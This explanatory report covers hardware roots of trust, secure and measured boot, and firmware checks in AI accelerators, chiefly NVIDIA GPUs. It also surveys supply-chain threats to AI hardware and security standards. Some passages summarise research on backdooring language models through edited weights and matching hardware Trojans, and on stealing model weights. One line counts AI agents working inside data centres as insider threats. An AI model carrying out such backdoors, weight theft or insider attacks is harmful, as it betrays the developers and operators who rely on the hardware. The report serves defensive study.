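# Hardware Roots of Trust and Firmware Provisioning in AI Chips

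## What is a hardware root of trust?

A hardware root of trust is a small, fixed part of a chip that all the chip's later security checks depend on. In an AI accelerator, it determines which firmware may run. AI accelerators are processors built or used mainly for training and running AI models. Data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's TPU is another. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and controls its hardware beneath the operating system. Whoever controls an accelerator's firmware controls its memory, its links to other chips and its security settings, and higher-level software has few ways to detect this. Chip makers therefore put the first check in the silicon, where software cannot rewrite it.

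### The processors inside one AI server

An AI server contains many small computers. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Andrew Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, puts the number of small programmable controllers in a modern system at "tens or hundreds". Most of them run their own firmware. As NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains, this firmware is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so changes to it survive a restart.

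The DGX B200 is a server built around eight GPUs from NVIDIA, the US chip designer. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, one firmware update package covers the GPUs, the switches that connect them, the code that starts the main processor, the drives and the power supplies. Updating the components on the motherboard side one after another takes about 85 minutes.

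The host CPU is the main processor, which runs the operating system and ordinary programs. Its boot firmware (the BIOS, or UEFI in newer machines) sets up the hardware and then starts the operating system. Some processors also have microcode, a layer below the boot firmware. It is the lowest layer of updatable control code and defines how the processor carries out certain instructions. A CPU maker can use a microcode update to change what an instruction does in chips it sold years ago.

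Besides the circuits that do the arithmetic of AI, each accelerator contains several small processors. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes the ones in NVIDIA's GPUs, which handle start-up, power management and security. After a reset they run firmware that sets the GPU's core parameters, and most of the GPU is unusable until they finish, as Fernandes notes in a proposed change to the Linux driver. Kernel developers call this firmware "ucode", but it is an ordinary program for a small processor, not microcode, which defines a processor's instructions. In the recent Hopper and Blackwell generations, one of these small processors is the GPU's root of trust and starts before any other firmware runs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

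A GPU may also carry code that the host CPU runs while the server starts. Regenscheid warns that, for reasons like this, a GPU could be used to attack the rest of the system. Network cards also carry such code, and they pose a further risk because their firmware handles the data entering and leaving the server. Altered firmware could send copies of that data elsewhere or intercept a connection without being detected.

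The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer on the server board that lets operators control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. It has its own memory and network connection. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list things a technician can do through the BMC, such as working as if at the server's own keyboard and screen, switching the power on or off, and updating the firmware of the host and its peripherals. They say the effects could be "catastrophic" if an attacker had this access. Although the BMC does no AI work, its firmware matters about as much to the server's security as the GPU's firmware does.

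### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The checks on all this code use three tools from cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba. It turns "Hello", which differs by a single bit, into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash, or to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. So anyone who knows the right hash of a firmware file can detect any change to the file.

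A hash does not show who made a file, because an attacker can hash an altered file as easily as the vendor can hash the original. To prove a file's origin, the vendor uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the signing key secret and gives the public key to everybody. To sign a firmware file, the vendor computes the file's hash and combines it with the signing key to produce a digital signature, which it sends with the file. The chip computes the hash again and uses the public key to test it against the signature. The test succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature was made with the matching signing key. Because the public key can check signatures but cannot create them, a chip needs no secret to check firmware, only a public key that nobody can swap for another.

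A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain owner. A machine that accepts the signer's key can use it to check the certificate and then accept the key it lists. The DGX B200 update, for instance, adds a newer Microsoft key to those the server accepts, and NVIDIA signed the addition with its own platform key. A server that already accepts NVIDIA's key can then accept Microsoft's. Another certificate could justify accepting NVIDIA's key, but the server would then need a reason to accept the key that signed that certificate. The series eventually ends at a key that the machine accepts without proof because it was there from the beginning.

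### Where checking stops

If one program checks another, something must check the first program, and so on. A root of trust is the component where this chain ends. All later checks depend on it, and nothing beneath it checks it. NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".

"Trusted" here means that the rest of the system depends on the component, not that the component has been shown to be reliable. Regenscheid writes that a root of trust must always behave as expected because "its misbehavior cannot be detected", and Chen, Franklin and Regenscheid (2012) had already used nearly the same words about phones in *Guidelines on Hardware-Rooted Security in Mobile Devices*. Any warning about a faulty root would have to come from the root itself or from code that the root allowed to run. The vendor is therefore responsible for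 getting the root right, as Regenscheid says, and everyone else has to rely on the vendor's design and on whatever outside review the vendor allows.

A root of trust can do several jobs, and a chip need not do all of them. Chen and colleagues separate five:

- **Verification.** The root checks signatures on code, using a public key that it can reach and an attacker cannot replace.
- **Measurement.** It computes a hash of code or settings and records it as evidence of what the device loaded. The recorded hash is itself called a measurement.
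- **Storage of secrets.** It holds secret keys and uses them on request without letting them out.
- **Integrity.** It keeps the measurements safe from alteration. They are no secret, so the protection they need is against writing and not against reading.
- **Reporting.** It signs the measurements with a key tied to the device, so that an outsider can rely on them. (A signed report of this kind is an attestation.)

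These roles are logical, so one component can fill several of them, or several components can share one. *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the standards, gives a similar list and adds that the root is often a chip. The distinctions matter when a vendor advertises a "root of trust" without saying which roles it fills. A chip with verification but no reporting may block bad firmware and still give its owner no evidence of what it is running.

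Regenscheid observes that a platform such as a server may need several independent roots of trust, because its parts come from different makers and sit behind separate boundaries. In the DGX B200, NVIDIA lists external root-of-trust components for the BMC, for the host's boot firmware and on the GPU tray, in addition to the root inside each GPU. A device too simple to have its own root can rely on another device for help, provided that device is itself trustworthy.

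### Why read-only memory, and why fuses

If the first code a chip runs were stored in ordinary rewritable memory, an attacker who gained write access even once could delete the signature check, and the chip would then accept any firmware the attacker chose at every later start. Reinstalling the operating system would not fix this. Something similar has happened to servers. In *Using Hardware-Enabled Security to Ensure 5G System Platform Integrity*, Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026) cite LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that can install itself in a server's firmware, where it survives reinstallation of the operating system and is invisible to malware scans run from it. They argue that security software in the firmware would not solve the problem, because whatever defeats the firmware will most likely defeat that software too.

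The first code the chip runs is stored in its internal read-only memory (the boot ROM), whose contents the maker fixes during manufacture. Malware cannot alter this code, which is why many roots of trust are built in hardware, according to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016). Chen and colleagues add that hardware roots have a smaller attack surface, and that the later the first measurement happens after a reset, the more chances an adversary has had to interfere with it.

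A mistake in a root stored in read-only memory lasts as long as the chip. A vendor can avoid this by making the root updatable and verifying every change before it takes effect, and Regenscheid accepts both designs. But the updatable design needs another component to verify the changes, and the root's security then depends on that component.

Read-only memory is also limited because its contents are part of the chip's design, so they are the same in every chip of that design. It can't hold values that must differ from chip to chip or that become known only after the chip is made, such as a secret that gives the device its identity, the public key of the company that will sign its firmware, or a setting that closes the debugging port. Makers store these values in one-time-programmable fuses, which are on-chip memory cells that can be written only once and cannot be reset. O'Reilly's *Root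 of Trust* lists fuse bits as one of the usual places for the root key.

Because a burnt fuse cannot be restored, a row of fuses can store a minimum firmware version that can rise but never fall, with each burnt fuse representing one step. Fuse space is limited, so designers often store only the hash of a public key. A 3,072-bit RSA key takes up 384 bytes, while its SHA-384 hash takes up 48. The full key then arrives with the firmware. In the procedure Regenscheid describes, the device hashes the key it receives, compares the result with the stored hash, and uses the key to check the firmware's signature only if the two match. If an attacker supplies a different key, the device will reject it because its hash will not match.

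All of this depends on the fuses holding the right values. Provisioning is the process that writes those values and installs the first firmware.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Code in read-only memory has to be small and cannot do everything the device needs at start-up. Instead, it checks the next piece of code, which checks the one after that, and so on until the device is running. This start-up sequence is called a chain of trust. The check can take two forms.

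In secure boot, each piece of code verifies the signature on the next and starts it only if the signature is valid. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this process for both the GPU and the host of an AI server. The GPU executes only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The host holds a set of certificates, many of them preloaded for operating-system vendors such as Microsoft and Red Hat. It halts if the operating system's first program is unsigned, or if the certificate for its signature is missing or revoked.

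In measured boot, each piece of code computes a hash of the next, records it in protected storage, and then starts the next piece whatever the hash is. In the servers that Bartock and colleagues tested, the storage was a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that server makers commonly install. Someone can later compare the recorded hashes with a list of acceptable ones.

Suppose a device boots in three stages. Stage one is the code in read-only memory, so it is the root of trust. Stage two is a loader in rewritable memory, and stage three is the main firmware. The correct hashes of stages two and three are *h*₂ and *h*₃. An attacker changes one byte of stage two, which gives it a very different hash, *h*₂′.

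With secure boot, stage one reads stage two, computes *h*₂′ and checks it against the vendor's signature. The check fails because the vendor signed *h*₂. Stage one then stops, or loads a backup copy if the designer provided one. The altered byte never runs, and neither does stage three. To pass the check, the attacker would need a valid signature on *h*₂′, which requires the vendor's secret key. The check protects the owner from the altered code, but the machine may not start.

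With measured boot, stage one computes the same *h*₂′ and puts it on record. The details of the recording matter here. A TPM has registers that no program can simply overwrite. A register *R* returns to a known value, say zero, when the machine resets, and after that the only permitted operation is to "extend" it with a new measurement *m*:

*R* ← hash(*R* followed by *m*)

After an untampered start, the register holds

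hash(hash(0, *h*₂), *h*₃)

and after the tampered one it holds

hash(hash(0, *h*₂′), *h*₃).

Stage one then starts the altered stage two, which is supposed to measure stage three but can record any value in place of *h*₃. But stage one entered *h*₂′ before the altered code ran, and no later entry can remove it. To hide the change, the attacker would have to find a value that returns the register to exactly what an untampered start produces, which a sound hash function makes infeasible. From the first wrong entry onwards, however, the record is not evidence of anything, because altered code may have written the rest of it.

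With measured boot alone, a device containing an attacker's code still boots and runs until somebody checks the register. Bartock and colleagues write that their roots of trust "will not prevent attacks" on the servers. The roots of trust do let the operator's scheduling software keep sensitive programs off any server whose measurements don't match the list.

Secure boot cannot distinguish between validly signed versions of the same code. If the vendor has signed forty versions of stage two, all of them pass. Measured boot can distinguish between them because each version has its own hash. Designers can combine the two methods, and an owner needs the measurements to know exactly which version is running, even on a machine that refuses unsigned code.

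### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved a piece of code, but not that the code is free of flaws. The DGX B200 release mentioned above fixes a memory leak in the BMC and includes security updates for the GPU tray. Because the GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, any GPU firmware that the release replaced had passed its signature check at every start, despite any flaws. Similarly, a measurement identifies the code exactly, but someone has to examine that code to determine whether it is safe.

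Firmware with a known vulnerability keeps its valid signature after the vendor publishes a fix, so an attacker may be able to reinstall it on a patched device and exploit the vulnerability. Regenscheid describes version checks during updates as the protection against this kind of rollback. Storing a minimum version in fuses is a stronger form of the same protection.

Both kinds of boot also examine code at the moment it loads. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, hardware in NVIDIA's GPUs prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. However, an attacker who finds a bug in the running firmware may be able to make the approved code do the wrong thing by giving it the right input, and the hash recorded at start-up will still be correct.

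Anyone who steals the vendor's signing key can make valid signatures that a chip cannot distinguish from the vendor's own. Regenscheid therefore asks vendors to plan for replacing a compromised key, which is harder when the key, or its hash, is stored in fuses that can be written only once.

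## Who would tamper with an AI chip's firmware, and what would they gain?

States have the strongest reasons and the best means to tamper with an AI chip's firmware. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, warn that malicious actors, including nation-states, target servers and accelerators to "install backdoors, steal intellectual property, or enable sabotage". A backdoor is a hidden way past a system's protections. They describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured because demand has grown so fast. Criminals also alter firmware, usually to pass off cheap hardware as something better. Insiders may have access that a foreign intelligence service lacks, and Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents working inside a data centre as insiders.

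### From the design office to the second-hand market

An accelerator's designers usually license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies and use those companies' design software. An employee, a block supplier or someone who has broken into the designer's or supplier's network could add a hidden malicious circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, or weaken the signature check in the boot ROM. Every chip of that design would then have the flaw. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes circuits that disable unlicensed chips, lists a backdoor added during design or manufacture as one way to bypass or misuse those circuits.

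Staff at the foundry, the factory that makes the chip, receive the complete layout and could in principle change the circuits or the boot ROM. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a malicious foundry or block supplier that makes an accelerator's arithmetic units wear out early. The attacker wants the chip to pass the designer's tests when new and start making errors later. Such tampering takes rare skill, but no later check can be relied on to undo it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI developers against states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note that a backdoor installed during manufacture can bypass all other security mechanisms.

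After packaging joins the processor to its memory, machines test each chip. These machines need deep access, so debugging ports that will be closed before the chip reaches the customer may still be open. Makers may also write fuses at this stage. A dishonest test contractor could copy a chip's secrets, leave a port open, or write the hash of an attacker's public key, which would make the chip treat the attacker's firmware as genuine.

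Contract manufacturers then mount the chips on boards, add the BMC and network cards, and load firmware into separate memory chips. A worker could load altered firmware or solder on an extra part that changes data on its way from a memory chip to a processor.

Couriers, customs officers and warehouse staff may have the finished server for days during shipping. Someone who opens the case can rewrite an unprotected memory chip. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of neurotechnology security that also covers supply chains more generally, includes the cruder method of swapping the whole device for a lookalike.

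At the data centre, installers set the BMC's passwords, connect it to the management network and apply updates. Anyone with this access can try to replace firmware remotely. Some cloud customers may have similar access because they rent whole servers, with no software layer between them and the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson say this arrangement can let an attacker plant code in a server's boot firmware. Unless the operator checks and restores the firmware, the next customer gets the altered machine.

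Repairs give more people access to the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson write that components in the newest AI data centres fail daily and sometimes hourly, so faulty parts and replacements move in and out steadily. A buyer of second-hand accelerators may not know who owned them before or what firmware the last owner left on them.

Tampering at the design stage affects the most chips, but it is hard to limit to particular targets. The altered chips may go to the attacker's own country, and each additional buyer might discover the change. Tampering in transit can target a single buyer, but the root of trust makes it harder. A GPU that runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware should reject firmware altered in a warehouse. The attacker would need a flaw in the signature check, a stolen signing key or a less protected component, such as an old BMC. An attacker who controls the vendor's signing system can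 send altered firmware as an update, without access to the physical supply chain.

### Stealing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training or following the developer's restrictions. Developers can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but an accelerator normally has to decrypt them before using them. A thief would want to tamper with the firmware because it controls the memory that holds the decrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can turn off its memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths.

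The thief still has to get the weights out of the building. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, and about six months at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that caps the outgoing data rate of any network holding the most sensitive weights, so that a theft fails even if nobody notices it.

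Most thieves seeking model weights would have easier options than tampering with firmware. RAND compiled 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, guessing passwords and finding extra copies with weaker protection. The FAR.AI talk *Security* mentions that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops. RAND also cites two leaks of leading models, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the weights appear to have come from someone with legitimate access.

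Even a thief with physical access may not need to alter any firmware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes how researchers extracted entire models by recording unencrypted traffic on the link between a GPU and its host. Tampering with firmware becomes worthwhile mainly when a developer has blocked these other routes.

### Altering a model's behaviour

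A developer can check the hash of a model file before loading it, but tampered firmware could later change the weights in the accelerator's memory without changing the file or its hash. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model in ways that ordinary security tools do not detect.

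Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, cites a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An operator would soon notice a failure that large. Making a model misbehave only when it receives a secret signal is much harder, because the attacker has to know which of its billions of weights to change.

A supplier that builds a custom accelerator for one customer's model may have that knowledge. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) examines a supplier that receives the customer's language model, edits its weights and adds a matching Trojan to the accelerator. The edited model appears harmless on trusted hardware but can produce malicious behaviour on the supplier's accelerator. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a similar attack on small custom chips for devices outside data centres. In both cases, a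 customer who tests the model on another machine will miss the problem. Both attacks rely on altered circuits, however, and a company selling standard GPUs does not normally receive its customers' weights.

An attack of this kind could be mistaken for an ordinary hardware fault. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gives wrong arithmetic results without warning. An operator who found strange results would probably suspect a faulty chip first.

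Corrupting the training data or the software is usually simpler than tampering with firmware. Guo and Tomlinson recount how, in December 2022, attackers got a malicious component called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models, without having to touch any hardware.

### Disabling computing capacity at a chosen time

Accelerators cannot start without their firmware, so an attacker could plant code in it that waits for a date or a command and then shuts the chips down. If the code also overwrites the firmware, restarting the machines won't help. A state might keep such an implant for a crisis, when losing AI services would harm a rival most. Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed server can halt a training run that lasts weeks, so the implant would not have to reach every chip. Chinese officials have said they suspect that American chips contain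 remote shut-off functions.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite internet modems on a network owned by the US company Viasat. According to Viasat, they entered through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the management network and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' flash memory. They needed no access to the factory. An attacker who reached the BMCs of an AI data centre might be able to do something similar.

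An attacker could also deny service by targeting the power and cooling systems, as Guo and Tomlinson note. Tampering with firmware works better when the attacker wants to disable equipment at many sites at once or make the damage hard to repair. But a mass shutdown exposes the implant, so the attacker can probably use it only once.

### Keeping hidden access

An intruder who has broken into a server's operating system may lose access when the owner reinstalls it, but firmware malware such as LoJax stays in place. Guo and Tomlinson point out that such malware can survive even disk replacement, and they rank threats to firmware integrity among the most significant for AI data centres. The BMC is especially useful to an intruder because it can control how the host starts.

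In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware in iLO, the BMC built into Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The malware blocked firmware updates but made them appear to succeed, so an administrator who applied one would have believed the server was clean. Its operators used it to wipe the servers' disks.

Hiding in the GPU itself is harder, because secure boot should stop altered firmware from running and a reset clears any code held only in working memory. An intruder would do better to hide in a less protected part of the server and attack the GPU from there. Many would not tamper with firmware at all, because a stolen administrator password can also let them back in after a reinstallation.

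### Interceptions, counterfeits and the Supermicro dispute

The best-documented case of tampering during shipment involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In a 2010 NSA document, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, an NSA manager describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on to the buyers. One implant made contact with the agency several months later. A leaked NSA catalogue of surveillance tools, published by *Der Spiegel* in December 2013, included implants for the boot firmware of Dell and HP servers. Cisco, whose equipment appeared in a photograph of one interception, later began sending some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected with the customer.

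Counterfeit hardware is also well documented, but the usual motive is money. Osborne warns of counterfeit chips entering global distribution. In 2020 the security company F-Secure took apart two fake Cisco network switches and found that the counterfeiters had defeated secure boot, the checks meant to stop altered software from running. F-Secure found no backdoor in either switch. The case matters for AI chips because people with only a commercial motive had got past these checks.

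The known relabelling of accelerators was done to deceive customs officers. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a smuggling network that allegedly bought NVIDIA GPUs, removed their labels in American warehouses and relabelled them with an apparently fictitious brand, "SANDKYAN". The prosecutors did not allege that anyone had altered the firmware, but the case shows that accelerators can pass through several unknown parties with false papers.

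The most famous allegation of hardware tampering remains unproven. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, a US company that used subcontractors in China. The article, which cited 17 unnamed sources, said that the chips could interfere with the BMC and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware.

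Bloomberg did not retract the article. In 2021 it published a longer one, which alleged that the Pentagon had found servers with malicious code in their start-up chips in 2010. Supermicro rejected that account too. The method is feasible. In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson showed that a small added circuit could alter a Supermicro BMC's firmware as the BMC read it from memory. But nobody has publicly produced one of the boards that Bloomberg described, so the allegation remains unproven.

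There is no known, publicly confirmed case of a firmware implant in an AI accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson name real attacks on AI software, but none that involved tampering with accelerator hardware or firmware. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since few people outside the vendors can examine accelerator firmware. RAND's national security interviewees also said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

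### RAND's security levels and their successors

Defenders have no confirmed case to study, so they have had to plan from estimates of what attackers could do. The most influential estimates come from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
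|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The experts scored each of the 38 attacks from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally placed a defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it prevents. The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers on supply-chain attacks varied widely, and they agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. The estimates are therefore least certain for the attacks and attackers that matter most for firmware. RAND also considered only the theft of weights, so its levels do not directly cover sabotage or altered behaviour.

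Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, extend the top level to cover both. Their draft of March 2026 assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Accelerators that handle the most sensitive models would need:

- a built-in root of trust, with an identity key embedded during manufacture, and firmware that only the manufacturer can sign;
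- attestation of the firmware that the chip loaded;
- memory that the host cannot read, under the accelerator's own control;
- encrypted links between accelerators;
- signature checks on all code that the accelerator runs, including the AI workload itself;
- protection against physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted.

The draft would also require chip makers to guard against tampering during design, manufacture and integration, and to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors. Buyers would use approved suppliers, inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Sampling can show that a security feature is missing from a whole batch, but it is unlikely to find a single altered unit. If one accelerator in 10,000 has an implant and the buyer tests 100 at random, the sample has a 1% chance of even including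 it. The rule on signed firmware also relies on trusting the manufacturer, and a state that could steal or demand its signing key could sign altered firmware that would pass the check.

Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial accelerators fall short. In NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend partly on the host CPU. Commercial vendors also generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. New security features must be in the design before manufacturing begins, so the group wants AI companies to negotiate with chip makers years ahead. Its target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, and it lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by then.

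RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and concludes that developers could build SL5 facilities now with proven technologies. But these facilities would only run trained models, with fixed software and very limited connections. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect training and research as well, where the code changes constantly.

Other reports extend RAND's approach or call for funding to carry it out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies it to the know-how behind AI systems and identifies 44 kinds of attack. IFP, a US think tank, proposed a national programme to reach SL5 and listed hardware security as the first need. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes hardware supply chain security as neglected and recommends government funding for research on it.

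## How does an AI chip check its firmware at start-up?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the easiest AI chips to follow through start-up because the Linux kernel documentation describes the sequence. The documentation accompanies nova-core, an open-source driver (software that lets an operating system control a device) that Linux developers, including NVIDIA engineers, are still writing. The driver has to deliver much of the GPU's firmware, so its developers need to know which pieces the chip needs and in what order. Most AI data centres use NVIDIA's own driver instead. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced that driver on an H100, a Hopper GPU, and found the same main steps.

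The sequence starts the GPU system processor (GSP) with the GPU's main control firmware, GSP-RM, which sets up the GPU and manages its memory and other resources. The firmware comes from the host, which an attacker may control, so the GPU needs a way to accept it without trusting the host. NVIDIA solved this problem differently in the Ampere generation (2020) than in Hopper and Blackwell.

### Ampere

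In an Ampere GPU, several small processors share the work of checking firmware, which they run at different privilege levels. "Heavy-secure" code can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its signature using boot ROM code built into the small processor. "Light-secure" code has less access, and heavy-secure code verifies it and then starts it. The host CPU can submit heavy-secure code for checking, but it does not normally load light-secure code itself.

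The sequence has five steps:

1. After a reset, a heavy-secure program named FWSEC runs on the GSP. It comes from the VBIOS, the boot firmware stored on the GPU's own board. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, it verifies firmware for other small processors and loads it onto them. One of these then sets the chip's basic parameters.
2. The driver waits for a signal that this work is complete, as the Linux kernel documentation on device initialisation requires.
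3. The driver runs FWSEC again with a different command. This time FWSEC sets aside a write-protected region of memory for power-management data, which only heavy-secure code can access from then on.
4. The driver gives a program named Booter to SEC2, the GPU's security processor. SEC2's boot ROM checks the signature on Booter and starts it at the heavy-secure level.
5. Booter checks the signature on GSP-RM, loads it onto the GSP and starts it at the light-secure level.

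The read-only code in SEC2 checks only Booter, and Booter checks GSP-RM. An attacker who controls the host could make the GPU unusable by withholding either program, but a substitute without a valid signature should fail at step 4 or 5.

This division of work makes it harder to load SEC2's later firmware. After Booter finishes, SEC2 needs a different, light-secure program for its regular duties. The host CPU can't load it, and neither can GSP-RM, which is only light-secure. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the GSP interrupts GSP-RM and temporarily runs a heavy-secure program that loads SEC2's new firmware. The GSP then returns to GSP-RM.

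The documentation uses examples from the GA102, an Ampere chip for graphics cards. The A100, the Ampere GPU that AI companies bought in large numbers, uses a different chip, the GA100. *Introduce GspBootMethod* (Courbot, 2026), a change to the nova-core driver, groups the GA100 with the older Turing generation because both need an extra loader before FWSEC can run. The rest of the sequence is the same.

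### Hopper and Blackwell

From Hopper onwards, a dedicated root of trust, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), controls the start of the sequence. It begins running from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, whatever the host is doing. The sequence then goes as follows:

1. The FSP completes its own secure boot, which includes loading further firmware from a flash memory chip on the board.
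2. When the driver loads, it reads a certain register over and over until the value shows that the FSP is ready.
3. The driver places two programs in ordinary host memory. One is GSP-RM and the other is a small loader, GSP-FMC. Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", meaning the first code in the GSP's start-up that NVIDIA can change after making the chip. Both programs normally come with the driver package.
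4. The driver sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it contains the loader's address in memory, a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. It also contains the position and size of a protected memory region, and the address of the start-up settings for the GSP.
5. The FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and starts it on the GSP.
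6. The loader reserves memory inside the GPU, copies GSP-RM into it, checks it and starts it.
7. The FSP sends the driver a reply that reports success or an error.

In steps 5 and 6, the files are copied into the GPU before they are checked. The originals are in host memory, where an attacker who controls the host can change them at any time. If the FSP checked the loader there and then copied it, the attacker could swap the file between the check and the copy. This flaw is common in systems that check one copy and use another. Checking the copy inside the GPU avoids it, provided the host can't write to that copy.

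The FSP must also compute the loader's hash itself, because an attacker could send NVIDIA's genuine hash and signature with a different program. The kernel documentation states only that the FSP verifies the signature using the supplied key and hash.

The signature can't cover everything in the message, because NVIDIA signs the loader once, before shipping the driver, while the host chooses the memory region and settings each time the chip starts. An attacker who controls the host therefore can't change the firmware but can choose some of its inputs, so the firmware has to handle harmful values safely.

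The new design is much simpler for the driver's developers. The Ampere driver has to extract FWSEC from the VBIOS and coordinate two processors, while the Hopper driver waits and then sends one message. The message format has since changed slightly, and *Select FSP Chain of Trust version* (Hubbard, 2026), another nova-core change, uses version 1 for Hopper and version 2 for Blackwell. The design also lets NVIDIA update the main control firmware by releasing a new driver, without rewriting the flash memory. If someone tampers with the driver's copy of that firmware, it should fail the check at the next start. Tampering with the flash is a greater danger because the flash holds the code that runs earliest.

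### What ties the public key to the chip

The chain-of-trust message contains the public key that the FSP uses to check the signature. If the FSP accepted any key it received, an attacker could sign a malicious loader with their own key and send the matching public key.

The chip must therefore already hold something that identifies NVIDIA's key. This could be a hash of the key in one-time-programmable fuses, as in the procedure that Regenscheid describes, or a hash or the full key in the boot ROM. Alternatively, the FSP's firmware could contain a list of acceptable keys, which would be safe as long as the boot ROM had checked that firmware against a key fixed in the chip.

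The published designs of some other chips use the fuse method. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open-source chip designs, documents the method for Caliptra, a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products.

NVIDIA documents a similar arrangement for Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other devices. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* states that the boot ROM in Jetson Orin checks the first code using keys held in write-once fuses. The *Secure Boot* page for the newer Jetson Thor describes sixteen keys, any of which can sign the boot firmware. NVIDIA hashes each key, then hashes the sixteen results together. The fuses hold only that final hash, which would change if any of the keys changed.

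NVIDIA does not appear to have published an equivalent explanation for its data-centre GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention a key fused into the GPU, which the root of trust uses to establish the GPU's identity, and they state that only firmware signed by NVIDIA will run. They don't explain how the GPU checks that a signing key is NVIDIA's. It plausibly uses the Jetson method, but the documents don't show whether the key for this check is in fuses, in the boot ROM or in updatable firmware. The location would matter if somebody stole the signing key, because NVIDIA could send out an update to replace a key listed in firmware but not one in the boot ROM.

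### The second root of trust on the board

The FSP is an internal root of trust because it is part of the GPU chip. Many NVIDIA boards also have an external root of trust, a separate chip. Gu and colleagues identify the one on the H100 as the CEC1736, a small controller made by the US company Microchip.

An NVIDIA engineer explained the order of the firmware checks on the company's developer forum, in a thread about Hopper's root of trust and SEC2. The external root starts first, reads the FSP's firmware from flash memory, checks it and passes it on. The FSP's boot ROM then checks the same firmware again.

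When asked why the GPU needs an external root if the FSP could do the job, the engineer replied that the external chip "owns" the flash memory and controls updates to it. That makes the chip a sensible place to check the firmware read from the flash. The chip can also report on itself and on the flash contents without going through the host, so an operator can examine a GPU's firmware even if the host's operating system is compromised or not running.

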